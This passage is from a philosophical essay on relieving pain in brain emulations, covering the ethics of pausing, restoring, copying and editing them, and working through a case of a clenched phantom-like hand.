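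Anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation's mind, so Sandberg also proposes legal safeguards, including strict privacy and giving emulations ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, which is in a sense their body. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, replies that the people enforcing these rules would be as fallible and self-interested as those they were meant to restrain. He would prefer companies to compete to protect emulations. Emulations would pay from their earnings and could switch companies if they were badly treated. But an emulation in severe pain might be unable to earn anything, and a test copy that ran for ten minutes would have no time to choose a company.

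### Pausing, restoring and copying

If experience depends on activity, pausing an emulation would immediately stop all experience, including any pain, and give its builders time to look for the cause of the pain. Pausing wouldn't treat the pain, which would continue from the same point when the emulation resumed. The emulation would also lose time with other people, and might never be restarted if its builders ran out of money or interest.

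Sandberg also warns that we could end up with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure, because if it is wrong to let a human patient die, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Pausing them would save most of those resources, but a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to distinguish from switching them off.

Restoring an earlier state erases everything the emulation has learned since. That loss may be small if the builders reverse a bad edit after five minutes. If the pain developed slowly over a year, going back to a pain-free state would erase a year of memories, and the pain would probably return unless the builders had also removed its cause. An emulation of someone whose brain was scanned while they had phantom pain would have no pain-free state to restore. Restoring would also erase the emulation's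 memory of having suffered, which could make careless experiments easier to hide.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a fictional human emulation. The company that owns her erases her memories, returns her to more productive states, edits out unwanted thoughts and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad argue that each deleted copy may have been a separate person, and that the company plausibly wronged her by destroying it. They also argue that Emma's consent wouldn't justify her treatment if the company had first shaped her to give it.

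The company did all this mainly for its own benefit, so the case against it doesn't rule out editing an emulation that asks for pain relief. It does suggest that builders should ask an emulation before editing it, and shouldn't rely on its approval afterwards.

Testing treatments on copies is the hardest option to justify. Each copy would start with the original's pain, and some would receive signals that made it worse. Bradley and Saad point out that a benefit to one individual doesn't make up for a wrong to another, just as a thief can't repay a victim by giving a present to a stranger. Relief for the original therefore wouldn't compensate the copies.

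Using copies wouldn't necessarily reduce total pain either. Suppose the builders have 20 possible settings, only one of which works, and each takes ten minutes to test. Testing them in random order on the original until one works would take 10.5 tests on average, or 105 minutes. Testing all 20 at once on separate copies would take only ten minutes, but the copies would go through 200 minutes of testing between them. The builders would then have to keep the 20 extra emulations running, store them or delete them.

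A result from a copy might not apply to the original, because random noise could make the two behave differently. Builders could avoid this by giving both runs the same noise. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs would contain two experiences or one, but a test copy that receives a different signal is no longer identical, so it could still have its own experience. It would be better to start by testing the signals on a model of only the hand and spinal cord, which is much less likely to be conscious.

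### A clenched, painful hand

Suppose an emulation reports that its right hand is clenched so tightly that the nails dig into the palm, and rates the pain at 8 out of 10. The builders copied the brain and spinal cord of someone with two healthy hands, and they supply synthetic signals at the dorsal roots. The emulation can see its simulated right hand lying open on a table.

The builders should first offer to pause the emulation, which changes nothing in the brain or the body, while they check the records. They should check whether any pain fibres from the hand are firing and whether the muscle spindles are sending the pattern for a closed fist. Vibrating a muscle's tendon makes its spindles fire and can make healthy people feel a still limb move, so wrong spindle signals could plausibly make an open hand feel closed. If the builders find such an error, they should correct it before trying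 anything else.

If the signals look right, the emulation could try to open its hand while watching the simulated hand open. Doing the equivalent with a mirror relieved most of the clenching spasms in Ramachandran's first mirror-box study. The evidence from later trials is weak, but the attempt would take little effort and be easy to stop. The builders should stop if the pain rises, as it did for some patients in Chan's trial.

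The builders could then gradually strengthen the touch and position signals that accompany the movement. The evidence for this is thin, and the best of it is that nerve stimulation relieved pain in Petrini's two participants. That stimulation didn't match any movement, so the builders could also try gentle, steady touch on the palm.

The next step would be to silence all signals from the hand for a few minutes. There is strong evidence that nerve blocks relieve pain in amputees in the short term, but those patients had cut nerves and this emulation has no cut nerves. If the pain stopped, it must have depended on the synthetic signals, and the builders should go back to adjusting them. If it continued, something in the copied nervous system could sustain it without those signals.

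In that case, restoring an earlier state might be better than an edit, but only if the pain had begun recently and the builders knew what had set it off. The emulation might accept losing two hours of memory, and it should be the one to decide.

The next step would be to edit the spinal cord. With the emulation's consent, the builders could save its current state and then make the dorsal horn cells that serve the hand slightly harder to activate. The evidence for this comes from operations after avulsions, which injure the spinal cord. This emulation's spinal cord was never injured, so those operations are only a rough guide.

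Editing the anterior cingulate should be the last resort. The hand might still feel clenched afterwards, and although the emulation might mind that less, it might also care less about other things. If the emulation refused the edit, the builders could offer to pause it until someone found a better treatment, and agree with it on a date to wake it and ask again.
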